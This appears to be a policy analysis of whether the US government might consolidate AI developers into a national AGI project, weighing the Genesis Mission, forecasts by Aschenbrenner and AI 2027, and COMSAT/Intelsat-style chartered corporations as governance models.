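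This is the least certain step. Even in the scenario, industry advisers first persuade the president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president changes course only after a theft, a damaging leak and the near loss of America's lead over China. The merger also happens in only one of the scenario's two endings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they do not endorse many of the choices in either. In reality, shareholders would probably sue, and officials would have to accept the loss of the competition that helped American companies get ahead. A frightened government might go ahead anyway, so the forecast depends on that fear as well as on the technology.

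### How the dated predictions have fared

| Prediction | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year (Aschenbrenner) | Mid-2026 | Missed; at most about $60 billion in March 2026 |
| Open-source models fade (Aschenbrenner) | By mid-decade | Wrong so far |
| Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project (Aschenbrenner) | 2026 or 2027 | Began early, in 2024 |
| A government AGI project is under way (Aschenbrenner) | Late 2026 to 2028 | None by mid-2026; not yet overdue |
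| The president considers nationalization and defers it (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| The government consolidates rivals' computing (*AI 2027*) | November 2027 | Not yet due |

Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), the source of the revenue figures, calls the revenue forecast the essay's clearest miss. The error is not bad for a forecast made two years earlier. The mistake about open models matters more because the case for a national project depends partly, according to the two-year scorecard, on American companies having secrets that others cannot quickly reproduce.

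The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 brought the question of nationalizing AI labs to public attention. It concludes that whether governments do so will depend on how they perceive the risks and on sudden advances in AI.

In July 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters pushed back their median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. Kokotajlo and Lifland returned to earlier dates at the start of 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. FutureSearch had thought the scenario far-fetched, partly because it expected government intervention to slow AI down, but a year later it found many of the specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. Those predictions are mostly about technology, however,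 and the political predictions that matter most here remain untested.

### Does the Genesis Mission fit the forecast?

Some commentators think the project has already begun. An opinion piece in Maine's Sun Journal described the mission as a new Manhattan Project for American dominance in AI and AGI. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* also describes it as part of a race with China to AGI, but doubts that this is the right race to run. It also asks whether a president can create something so large by executive order, without Congress.

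Others reject the comparison. Zhang Zhipeng, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, argued that Washington was a customer for technology it neither controls nor understands. Girishankar and Borges, in *The Genesis Mission: Can the United States' Bet on AI Revitalize U.S. Science?*, called the mission an "institutional experiment". They pointed out that Trump gave it no new money or emergency powers, and warned that invoking the Manhattan Project does not replace the hard work of reforming institutions.

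The evidence so far favors the skeptics. Trump's order did not ask for a general model. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power, while the Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would allow Genesis less than $500 million. The forecasts also have the Defense Department in the lead. Aschenbrenner had defense contracting in mind, and OpenBrain's main agreement is with that department. A national AGI project could therefore begin without the Energy Department in charge, and the Genesis Mission could continue alongside it.

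Supporters of the AGI forecast can reply that the Manhattan Project also began with small research grants, and that Congress funded early work on "self-improving" AI models for science in 2025. Neither point shows that the mission will grow in the same way, but a modest first year does not rule out such growth.

### "Manhattan Project" and "Super Intelligence"

Officials' language is the most obvious evidence for the AGI reading, but it shows that they consider the work important and very little about how they plan to organize it. In the order, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. Wright had already used that comparison in July 2025, four months before the Genesis Mission existed, when he described leasing federal land for data centers as a step toward "the next Manhattan Project", according to the Department of Energy. Kratsios preferred the Apollo program, calling Genesis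 the largest mobilization of federal science since then.

The Department of Energy used "Super Intelligence" throughout the October 2026 award notice to describe quite ordinary research tools, whereas Aschenbrenner uses the term for AI far beyond human ability. Besides the fusion, RNA and geothermal work, the projects include an MIT effort to speed up calculations in particle physics, a University of Illinois search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and a University of Washington project to design enzymes. None of the project descriptions mentions training a general model.

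Some project titles still say "AI" where the department's summaries say "SI". The University of California, Irvine, for example, is building a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for managing underground reservoirs, which the department calls an "SI platform". Gil also said the winning teams had "already demonstrated" what SI could do when combined with scientific expertise and data, evidently referring to tools they had been using for months.

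The new term "Super Intelligence" is very weak evidence of a plan to build AGI. It may still help the department ask Congress for more money, and officials who use it every day may find a larger project easier to imagine. The notice covers only awards from the Office of Science, so it provides no information about the NNSA's secret work.

### What would count against the forecast

Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to test as written, because "some form" of government project could include almost any close relationship. If a large defense contract is enough, the prediction may already have come true and is not very informative. A more useful test is whether officials direct the main training runs of at least two formerly competing developers under one management.

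By that standard, the forecast will have failed if AI can do nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2028 and the leading developers are still training their models separately. If AI falls short of that level by then, the dates will have been wrong, but the argument about what governments do when AGI is near will remain untested. If the government gets the security it wants from separate companies through clearances, inspections and limits on release, that would be evidence for soft nationalization and against a merger.

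Changes in the Genesis Mission could provide earlier evidence. If the mission adds more suppliers, open models and university users, it will become less suitable as the core of a secret project. The forecast would look more likely if Congress granted the multiyear contracting authority that the commission requested, especially if the Pentagon then gave AI equipment a DX rating. The clearest sign would be leading researchers from rival developers moving to a guarded federal site to work on the same model.

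## The case for a chartered AI corporation modeled on COMSAT

To give the government more say over AI without taking over the developers, Congress could charter a company that the firms and the public own together, as it did for satellites with the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Writers on AI governance have drawn on COMSAT's history, and even more on that of Intelsat, the international organization that COMSAT initially managed.

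### Why Congress chose a mixed company

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all US overseas telephone calls, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite. It hoped to launch a commercial system soon after. The request surprised the government, which had no policy on the subject, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*.

AT&T planned to use satellites in medium orbits. These move across the sky as seen from the ground, so the system would have needed dozens of them and expensive ground stations to track them. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that AT&T would have served mainly the rich countries that already made most of the calls. President John F. Kennedy wanted to reach developing countries too, because the United States was competing with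 the Soviet Union for influence there.

Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself. The Justice Department also favored public ownership because it feared a monopoly. The Defense Department preferred a private system because it thought legislation would take too long. Congress was just as divided. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) reports that Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership, while Senator Robert Kerr wanted the telephone companies to take the lead. Kennedy proposed a new private company under government oversight.

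Kefauver's side called this a giveaway and filibustered the bill. They had a point. Leonard Marks, one of COMSAT's incorporators, told the COMSAT History Project that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology and then handed it over free, though with a mandate to look after the public interest.

Lee Loevinger, who then ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, believed the eventual compromise was partly his idea. In Seavey's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he recalled suggesting that the president appoint some of the directors, and thought this did as much as anything to break the deadlock. He was speaking 23 years later and admitted his memory of the period was patchy. The Senate passed the bill by 66 votes to 11, and Kennedy signed it on August 31, 1962.

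### Shares, directors and federal powers

Congress set out the company's structure in *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the third part of the act. COMSAT would be a for-profit company, not a government agency. FCC-approved communications carriers (telephone and telegraph companies such as AT&T) could together own up to half of its voting shares. No other shareholder could own more than 10%. Foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares outside the carriers' portion.

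COMSAT's board had 15 members. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, the carriers elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all the carriers' seats by itself.

COMSAT was formed on February 1, 1963 (COMSAT 1978). In June 1964 it raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, by selling shares at $20 each. Investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. AT&T, ITT, Western Union and other carriers bought half of the shares, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*.

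The government owned no shares, but it had far more power than three board seats would suggest. Under the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*:

- The president supervised COMSAT's relations with foreign governments, and the company had to tell the State Department about its negotiations abroad.
- NASA advised on the satellites and launched them, and COMSAT paid for the launches.
- The FCC approved the system's technical design, regulated rates and made sure that suppliers could compete for contracts. COMSAT needed its permission to borrow, to issue more shares or to expand substantially.
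- The FCC could also order the company to expand. If the State Department thought it in the national interest, the FCC could begin proceedings to require service to a particular foreign place.
- The attorney general could take COMSAT to court for acting against the purposes of the act.
- Congress could amend or repeal the act at any time.

In the United States, only the government could put a satellite into orbit, which gave it an advantage over private companies. That advantage would be hard to reproduce for AI because private companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips.

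### What COMSAT achieved

COMSAT's most important early decision was to choose a geosynchronous satellite designed by Hughes Aircraft over the medium-orbit one that AT&T and the electronics company RCA jointly offered. A geosynchronous satellite circles the Earth once a day and appears to stay in one place. Three of them could cover most of the world.

Hughes began the design at its own expense, and NASA then paid it about $4 million for three prototypes. The first failed, but the next two worked. COMSAT therefore bought a technology that others had already shown to be possible. A company chartered to develop AGI would have a much harder job, because it would have to invent its main product as well as sell it.

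NASA launched COMSAT's first satellite, Early Bird, on April 6, 1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls at once. Whalen estimates that it offered almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at almost a tenth of the price. By July 1969, only eight years after Kennedy committed the country to a global satellite system, the system reached the whole world, just in time for half a billion people to watch the first Moon landing.

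The annual charge for a voice circuit also fell, from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 by the early 1980s. Pelton, who worked for both COMSAT and Intelsat, puts the decline at about 94% after inflation. Some of it came from better satellites and digital equipment, which another owner might also have bought, but COMSAT quickly did what Congress had asked.

### How Intelsat divided the votes

COMSAT operated the satellites for Intelsat, which owned them. The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964. Their agreement was temporary, because the Americans wanted to start quickly and the Europeans expected to bargain better once their own technology had improved.

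Each member's vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, the Americans also needed the agreement of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant persuading at least some Europeans. On certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them.

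A dispute over Intelsat's second series of satellites shows how this worked. NASA needed better communications with the ships supporting its crewed space flights, and offered to pay for an improved Early Bird. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a larger satellite that more European countries could use. The Americans eventually got their way, but only after COMSAT's John Johnson, who chaired the committee, persuaded the members to build NASA's satellite first. Most decisions were unanimous.

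COMSAT cast the American votes, although it was a private company owned by AT&T and thousands of ordinary shareholders. The president could supervise its dealings with other countries.

The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. They capped the US vote at 40% and phased out COMSAT's management of the system by 1979. American officials had expected to lose some influence eventually, and accepted this in return for control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

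### Whether the public directors mattered

President Lyndon Johnson's first appointees included Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors, a prominent labor leader, and a prominent educator. Donner stayed for more than a decade, and the White House (1975) announced his reappointment until 1977. Later choices could be more political. The White House (1988) announced the nomination of Thomas Griscom, who had just left his post as President Ronald Reagan's assistant for communications and had once run the Senate Republicans' campaign committee.

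The act gave these directors the same vote as other board members, with no veto and no special duty to report to the public. Loevinger said they represented the government's interest, but he had no particular kind of person in mind and thought it impossible to predict whom a president would appoint. He had also come to believe that it was "an illusion" to expect an institutional arrangement to preserve one interest indefinitely.

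An amendment to COMSAT's charter supports his doubts. In *Public Law 91-3* (1969), Congress linked the carriers' seats to their shareholding. Below 45% of the shares, the carriers would lose one of their six seats to the other shareholders, and below 8% they would lose all of them. Once the carriers fell below 40%, the other shareholders would elect eight directors, a majority of the board. The president's three directors could then no longer decide a dispute between the two groups, as they could when each group elected six.

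There is little sign that the public directors changed what COMSAT did. Their main contribution was probably to make the company acceptable to enough senators. In practice, the government controlled the company through the FCC, the State Department and NASA.

### Competition and the end of COMSAT's special status

COMSAT and Intelsat had little competition at first. In 1965 the White House prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and the Soviet Union's rival system, which began in 1971, stayed small. Several countries then launched satellites for national or regional use. In 1984 Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and the first transatlantic fiber-optic cable followed in 1988.

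Pelton blames Intelsat's loss of support partly on its owners. Most were national telephone monopolies, which bought cheap satellite capacity and kept charging customers high prices. Whalen reports that the price of an international call fell from more than $10 a minute to less than $1, so some savings reached callers. Even so, large customers such as banks wanted more choice.

In 2000 Congress passed a law to privatize Intelsat and open the market. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, NASA's duties to COMSAT and most of the FCC's special powers over it ended on March 17 of that year. The defense company Lockheed Martin bought COMSAT soon afterward. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and its competitor SES acquired it in July 2025.

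COMSAT succeeded for its first 15 or 20 years. It had a fairly clear task, and once that was complete, its privileges became hard to justify.

### Three proposals for AI

People have long treated this history as a model for other technologies. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) studied the two bodies as a possible pattern for future international telecommunications. MacAskill and Hadshar apply the idea to AGI. They add Intelsat to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because AGI, like satellite communication, would probably have mainly commercial uses. They present it as a useful addition, but not as clearly better than either.

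They draw three practical lessons from Intelsat: a small group of allies can agree faster than the whole world, temporary agreements let countries postpone their hardest disputes, and weighted votes can give the United States most of the control while leaving its allies some influence. They present Intelsat as an example of how an international AGI project might work, without claiming that such a project would be a good idea. They also acknowledge that AGI would have greater military importance than communications satellites and that governments have done much less of the development.

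MacAskill went further in a design that Forethought published as work in progress in January 2026. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of it, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. The plan reserves another 10% for countries that follow the project's rules on AI development and leaves 23% for new investors. Companies could buy shares but could not vote.

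The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations outside the project unless the project approves. MacAskill wants this near-monopoly so that the developers can slow down or stop at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them.

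The United States would have to pay heavily for its majority share. Founders invest in proportion to their shares, so if a training run cost $1 trillion, which MacAskill thinks possible by 2030, the United States would contribute $520 billion. COMSAT's founders, by contrast, raised all their money from shareholders.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, prefers to rely on private investors. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI, that people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and that the host government regulate the companies while promising not to seize them. In one version, there is a single American company, "AGI Corp". The government could give it the only license to develop AGI, restrict its rivals' access to chips, or let it buy those rivals.

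Bostrom gives several reasons to choose a chartered corporation over an Intelsat for AGI. It would use existing, ordinary company law, whereas a treaty might take years. Private investors would supply much of the money, and influential shareholders in many countries would have a reason to defend the company against expropriation. Current AI firms would probably rather own the project than work for it under contract. Bostrom concedes that other governments might find an official partnership more legitimate, and might dislike paying American tax on their share of the profits.

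Selling shares to many investors would not necessarily spread control among them. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that some shares could have one vote and others 1,000. If founders owned 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

None of these is a plan for a purely American company chartered by its own act of Congress. AGI Corp is the closest, but it would be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. Bostrom also wants to make it harder for the government to interfere with AGI Corp's ownership, whereas Congress used COMSAT's charter to gain power over the company and kept the right to change the terms.

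### COMSAT's rules applied to the Genesis partners

Congress could charter an AI company on COMSAT's original terms and give the carriers' role to the 11 firms that pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission in October 2026. Together, the firms could own up to half of the company and elect six directors. They might divide their half in proportion to their pledges.

COMSAT used cumulative voting, which gives each share as many votes as there are seats to fill and lets a shareholder put all of them behind one or two candidates. With six seats, a firm needs just over one-seventh of its group's votes to guarantee one director, two-sevenths for two and three-sevenths for three.

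| Partner | Pledge | Share of the firms' half | Share of the whole company | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 41.7% | 20.8% | Two for certain, probably three |
| AMD | $500 million | 20.8% | 10.4% | One |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8.3% | 4.2% | None for certain |
| The other eight, including Anthropic and Google | $700 million | 29.2% | 14.6% | Two, if they vote together |

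Nvidia falls just short of the 42.9% needed to guarantee a third director, but almost all the other firms would have to coordinate to deny it one. The two chipmakers would probably have four of the firms' six seats. Model developers would then be weak on the board of a company meant to develop AI models. Congress could avoid this by giving developers and chipmakers separate seats, or by basing shares on something other than donations.

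The president would appoint three of the 15 directors, or 20%. If everyone attended and a simple majority decided, those three would need five more votes to pass anything. If each group of directors voted together, any two of the three groups would have a majority, so the government's three votes would matter as much as the six held by either of the other groups. The groups are unlikely to keep voting together, however, because rival AI firms would often disagree and ordinary shareholders have little reason to vote as a bloc.

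| Arrangement | Who votes for the United States | Share of votes | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company on COMSAT's terms | Three presidential appointees | 20% of the board | Neither pass nor block a decision |
| Intelsat, 1964 | COMSAT | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | Block decisions; it needs allies to pass important ones |
| Intelsat, 1973 | COMSAT | At most 40% | No majority by itself |
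| MacAskill's project | A US government representative | 52% | Pass ordinary decisions and block major ones |

The difference between 20% and 52% is therefore larger than it looks. MacAskill's project would let Washington settle most questions without anyone else's consent, whereas a COMSAT for AI would give Washington a minority on the board and whatever powers Congress gave to regulators. The AI firms would presumably prefer the COMSAT model, since it would give them six directors and MacAskill's project would give them no votes.

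The 52% may also understate American control. Shares bought by companies would have no votes, so if companies bought all of the 23% that MacAskill leaves for new investors, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. That is just above the two-thirds that major decisions require, unless the plan counts nonvoting shares in the total. The outline of the plan also requires six of the nine founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this general rule, so as written it could let the United States make even major decisions alone.

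### The main objections

#### Dangerous technology could spread among members

Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. Such access was an attraction when the technology was satellites, but it could be disastrous for an AI model that helps people design weapons. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full access only to a few founders, perhaps the Five Eyes countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They leave open how the project would restrict dangerous capabilities while sharing useful ones.

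MacAskill's later design divides a model's encrypted weights among the founders, so nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds agree. This could stop one government from seizing the model or passing on a complete copy. It is less clear that it would stop theft, because data centers still need the weights to run the model and researchers would still know how they trained it. MacAskill proposes the design only if it is technically feasible, and admits that more participants could make security harder.

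A purely American company would avoid sharing technology with other governments, though it would still have to protect its technology from spies. COMSAT's rules would limit foreigners to 10% of the company if the AI firms owned half. Congress would need to change at least one other rule, which let even the smallest shareholder inspect and copy certain company records.

#### The firms would have conflicts of interest

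The carriers that owned COMSAT were also its customers and, because they owned undersea cables, its competitors. In Seavey's *Interview with Ted Westfall* (1985), a former director described early talks between AT&T, COMSAT and the rest of the industry about how to divide international traffic between satellites and cables. Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's former president, told the COMSAT History Project that the carriers' directors abstained from detailed discussions when the company considered offering satellite services within the United States.

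Abstaining is reasonable when a conflict of interest concerns one part of the business, but in an AI company the conflict might cover almost everything. Directors elected by Nvidia could not fairly help choose chips, and those elected by OpenAI could hardly discuss a new model that would compete with ChatGPT. Congress might do better to let the firms invest without electing directors, as MacAskill proposes, but then the firms would have less reason to join.

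#### The public might give away too much

Critics of COMSAT objected that private shareholders would profit from technology taxpayers had paid for. That objection applies less directly to AI firms, which have developed their leading models largely with private money, but it would apply to a chartered company's use of government scientific data, laboratory staff and federal land. A charter could require the company to pay for these, as COMSAT paid NASA for launches, or give the government shares in return. COMSAT's history is a reason to do one or the other, since its three public directors were poor compensation for hundreds of millions of dollars of research.

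#### A protected company might become complacent

COMSAT's regulators set its prices to allow a fair return on its investment, which gave it less reason to cut costs. Pelton remembers a colleague joking about an invention called "Bust Us", which would make the satellites ten times more efficient and force the company to cut its rates by the same factor. An AI company under similar rules might earn more by building another data center than by avoiding the need for it.

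Congress could reduce this risk by setting an expiration date or allowing competitors from the start. But competition would remove the main benefit MacAskill sees in a single project, the freedom to slow down. Anyone who thinks AGI is an ordinary commercial technology should therefore be wary of a chartered monopoly, while someone who fears losing control of AGI might accept higher prices and slower progress.

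## The view that the firms gain most and stay independent

Skeptics doubt that AI firms would accept a charter like COMSAT's, because the firms already get most of what they want without one. Working with the laboratories brings them customers, prestige and contact with scientific data, and some developers also get federal land. In return, the firms mostly contribute products they already sell, and the agreements give the government no shares, board seats or veto in any firm. On this view, the program is a subsidy that will leave the firms as independent as before.

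Few critics argue both that the firms gain most and that they stay independent. Physicists complain about research budgets, and House Democrats ask about data. The frankest account of the firms' commercial motive comes from an executive who likes the program.

### Contributions as a route to later sales

The government normally pays a contractor for a service. In the Genesis Mission, companies contribute first and hope to earn revenue later, according to Host's (2026) interview with Nilanjan Sengupta of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. Sengupta said the companies make an investment and face an opportunity cost, "and then the revenue will flow". He called the approach refreshing and thought it was less about money than about building something together. His candor about revenue is more persuasive than a critic's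 suspicion would be. However, he works for a consultancy, and the companies that train models may have other motives, such as learning where their models fail.

A donation could lead to sales. In July 2026 Google committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when someone uses a model. A research team with free tokens might spend months writing instructions for one model, connecting it to instruments and learning which of its answers to distrust. When the tokens run out, the laboratory must either start paying or use staff time to switch suppliers. The gift may also cost the donor less than its announced value. If Google could serve these researchers for half its list price, for example, the gift would cost it $20 million, which it might recover through one good contract.

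Some firms may also receive public money. In the Genesis order, Trump told Kratsios to work with research agencies on funding or prizes to encourage companies to take part, according to McKenzie. A company can therefore donate credits and compete for federal awards in the same program.

Defenders can reply that free samples are an ordinary way to sell software, and that scientists benefit in the meantime. The platform also offers a choice of models, which should make it harder for one supplier to lock scientists in. Most of the federal money has not gone to companies, either. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the Energy Department's first $320 million went largely to the national laboratories. Companies also lead few of the projects the department selected in July.

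The skeptics are probably right about the companies' motive, but a company can profit from a deal that is also good for the public. Whether the public benefits depends largely on what the laboratories pay once the credits expire, and on whether they have a real alternative by then. A laboratory could protect itself fairly cheaply by testing each important workflow on a second company's model while the first company's model is still free.

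### Whether the mission takes money from other research

The most detailed complaint comes from nuclear physicists. *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a letter to Congress from the leaders of the Division of Nuclear Physics, became a public petition in March 2026. The leaders thanked lawmakers for a record $866 million, 5% more than the year before, but researchers had just learned that most research budgets in the field would probably fall by a third. The physicists feared that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

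They suggested two causes. Congress had asked the Energy Department to prioritize running its nuclear physics facilities, and they thought the department was reading this instruction in a way that hurt research. Congress had also provided no dedicated money for the Genesis Mission, so they suspected the department was paying for it with other funds.

According to department figures in Rameika (2026), *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, 57% of the 2026 nuclear physics budget goes to operating facilities, 20% to construction and 23%, or about $199 million, to research. A cut of a third would mean a loss of about $100 million if the $199 million is the amount after the cut, or about $66 million if it is the amount before. Both are upper estimates, because the cut applied to most research budgets but not all.

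These figures do not show where the money went. The three categories add up to 100%, and none is called Genesis. Some of the mission's work may fall under nuclear physics research, since the department wants nuclear physicists to prepare data for AI and help with the national challenges on particle accelerators and fundamental physics. Facilities and construction may also have taken the whole difference.

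Some displacement is likely, because a new program without its own funding usually leaves less for other work when the budget hardly grows. The Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, received $8.25 billion in regular funding for 2026, according to the DOE Office of Science (2026). That was only $10 million more than in 2025, although a supplement from the 2021 infrastructure law brought the total to $8.4 billion. July's Genesis awards took more than $250 million from the department's existing budget, equal to about 3% of the Office of Science's total, though other offices may have contributed and the largest awards last three years.

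However, the mission cannot be the only cause. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office of Science, told Congress that core research funding had fallen 8.4% in two years. Lawmakers were still settling the 2026 budget at the time, so most of that decline came before the mission began. The coalition also said that available funding covered only 88% of operations at the office's 28 research facilities, which helps explain why Congress wanted to protect them.

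Gil's denial, which Zhang reported, and the physicists' complaint could both be right, depending on what counts as diversion. If the department stopped funding a university theory group and gave the same amount to a team training an AI model on nuclear data, an official could fairly say that the money was still paying for nuclear physics, but the theory group would have lost its grant. To settle the dispute, the department would have to publish what each field received before and after the mission began, with the AI projects listed separately.

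The White House's 2027 budget request added to critics' concerns. The figures below are from Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026).

| Office of Science division | Requested change for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Biological and Environmental Research | −54% |
| Basic Energy Sciences | −20% |
| High Energy Physics | −9% |
| Nuclear Physics | −9% |
| Fusion Energy Sciences | −6%, although its research would gain 7% |
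| Advanced Scientific Computing Research | −1% |
| Isotope R&D and Production | −1% |
| Whole office | −13%, to $7.14 billion |

Much of the environmental research that survived the cut would turn to "harnessing AI" and working with the Genesis Mission. This is the clearest sign of ordinary research giving way to the mission, but it is only a proposal, and hostility to climate research explains much of the cut. The White House's rejected plan would have moved $1.2 billion from hydrogen projects to three new AI supercomputers and some quantum research, taking the money from clean energy rather than physics.

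Kratsios told lawmakers in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission should be part of a larger federal research effort and not replace other agencies' work. That seems right even if one expects a great deal from AI, because AI models for science need new measurements to learn from and people who can check their predictions.

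However, this dispute is about the cost to other scientists and does not show that AI firms are getting the money. Universities lead most of July's projects, so much of any diverted money has probably moved from some academic researchers to others. The firms gain indirectly, because laboratories that use more AI in their research will buy more of it.

### Access to data and influence over priorities

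Decades of results from particle accelerators and fusion experiments are harder for a developer to buy than more chips. In a passage Lockwood quotes, the order promises users of the platform access to "appropriate datasets", and most of the concern is about who decides which datasets are appropriate.

House Democrats raised this early. MeriTalk reported that at a December 2025 hearing titled "Prioritizing American Science and Technology Leadership", they asked Gil whether the program would protect data privacy and include a diverse range of partners. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025), a listing of the same event, described the program as an effort to build a "private-sector integrated AI platform" from federal scientific datasets.

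A developer might learn a lot without copying a dataset. If scientists use its model on unpublished problems, their questions and corrections show where the model is weak and what a better one would need to do. The contract determines whether the developer may keep records of these exchanges and train on them.

The second concern is that companies can use the consortium's working groups to influence the rules for systems they hope to supply. They also had a head start, because the consortium had existed for five months before it opened to universities in July, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Gil told Wilkinson that the plan had been to include universities and philanthropies as well as companies "from the beginning", but five months is a long time when members are discussing standards that everyone else may have to follow.

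The mission may also affect which large instruments the country builds. Rameika's slides show that the department has asked a committee of outside advisers to rank new research facilities for the next ten years and to consider how each would support the Genesis Mission. A telescope or particle collider with little use for AI could rank lower. But federal officials chose that criterion, and it is hard to separate the firms' influence from the administration's own preferences. In a July report that AIP summarized, Kratsios recommended more support for start-ups and industry and less reliance on "a narrow set of legacy institutions".

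Some of the mission's supporters in Congress also want to help industry. In the *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission*, from the Office of Rep. Wittman, lawmakers asked for more investment in the national laboratories and universities and in programs that help companies bring new reactors to market. They wanted American industry to dominate that market worldwide. The letter shows that helping companies is part of the mission's appeal, but it isn't evidence that anyone has captured the mission, since an honest supporter could want the same.

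This argument has less evidence than the other two. The lawmakers asked reasonable questions but did not identify a firm that had misused federal data or steered an award to itself. The possible harm is larger, though, because the department cannot take back what a company has learned from confidential research, whereas it can restore a grant the next year.

### Why firms with their own money might stay out

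Skeptics can also use these criticisms to predict that the firms will stay independent. A company gives up independence when it needs something it cannot get any other way. AI developers have raised enormous sums from private investors, so the government has little to offer them in cash. Nvidia's pledge alone is more than twice what the Senate committee's draft would allow for the mission in 2027. Gil told Wilkinson that limited funding was one reason partnerships mattered, which suggests the mission for now needs the firms more than they need it.

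A merged body would require each firm to share research with its closest competitors and accept government directors or owners. The firm's investors would have to exchange shares in a company they chose for a stake in one that Congress designed. A developer that can already work with the laboratories under a short agreement, and leave when it ends, has no obvious reason to accept these terms.

The history of COMSAT shows a gap in the argument. AT&T was rich enough to plan its own satellite system, but it needed the government to launch the satellites, and it ended up as a minority shareholder in COMSAT. Wealth therefore keeps a firm from depending on government money, but it would not help much if the government controlled something else the firm needed, such as electricity, permission to export or the right to release a model.

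Some officials want the government to take a stronger role. Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that the government's posture toward AI should be "much more proactive". That could mean only a larger research program, and it falls far short of a merger, but it fits poorly with the idea that the government will always be a passive customer.

Capital could also become scarce. If investors lost confidence in AI, or if a single training run cost a trillion dollars, even the largest developers might welcome a public partner. The forecast is therefore most likely to hold over the next few years, while capital is plentiful and the government uses its other powers sparingly.

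### A poor bargain could still lead to a merger

Skeptics often hold both that the public is getting a poor deal and that the firms will stay independent, but neither claim implies the other. In Gil's version of the program, the public gets a good deal and the firms stay independent. COMSAT's critics feared the opposite, that a single company would receive publicly funded technology for nothing. A charter would therefore not necessarily satisfy those who oppose the Genesis Mission as a subsidy, because Congress could write the subsidy into the charter.

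At present, there is better evidence that the firms will stay independent than that they will gain most. They have kept their own shareholders, managers and products, and nothing in the Genesis Mission requires them to give these up. It is too early to say whether the public is getting a poor deal, since most of the research has barely begun and many of the donated credits are probably still unspent. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, sensibly advises Congress to require clear goals and then support the program. Without such goals, lawmakers will find it hard to tell whether the program is a good partnership or an expensive way to promote the firms' products.

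A bad deal could even make consolidation more likely. If laboratories became dependent on one company's model and the company then raised the price sharply, Congress might demand shares or a seat on the board in return for further public money, which would leave the company less independent.

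## Who supplies the computing power

Laboratories can switch between models, but training a leading one takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months. Whoever owns those chips largely decides what to train on them. If the laboratories had enough chips of their own, the government could begin an AGI project without any company's consent. A national project or a chartered corporation would have to rent, buy or commandeer private firms' machines if those firms own nearly all the chips.

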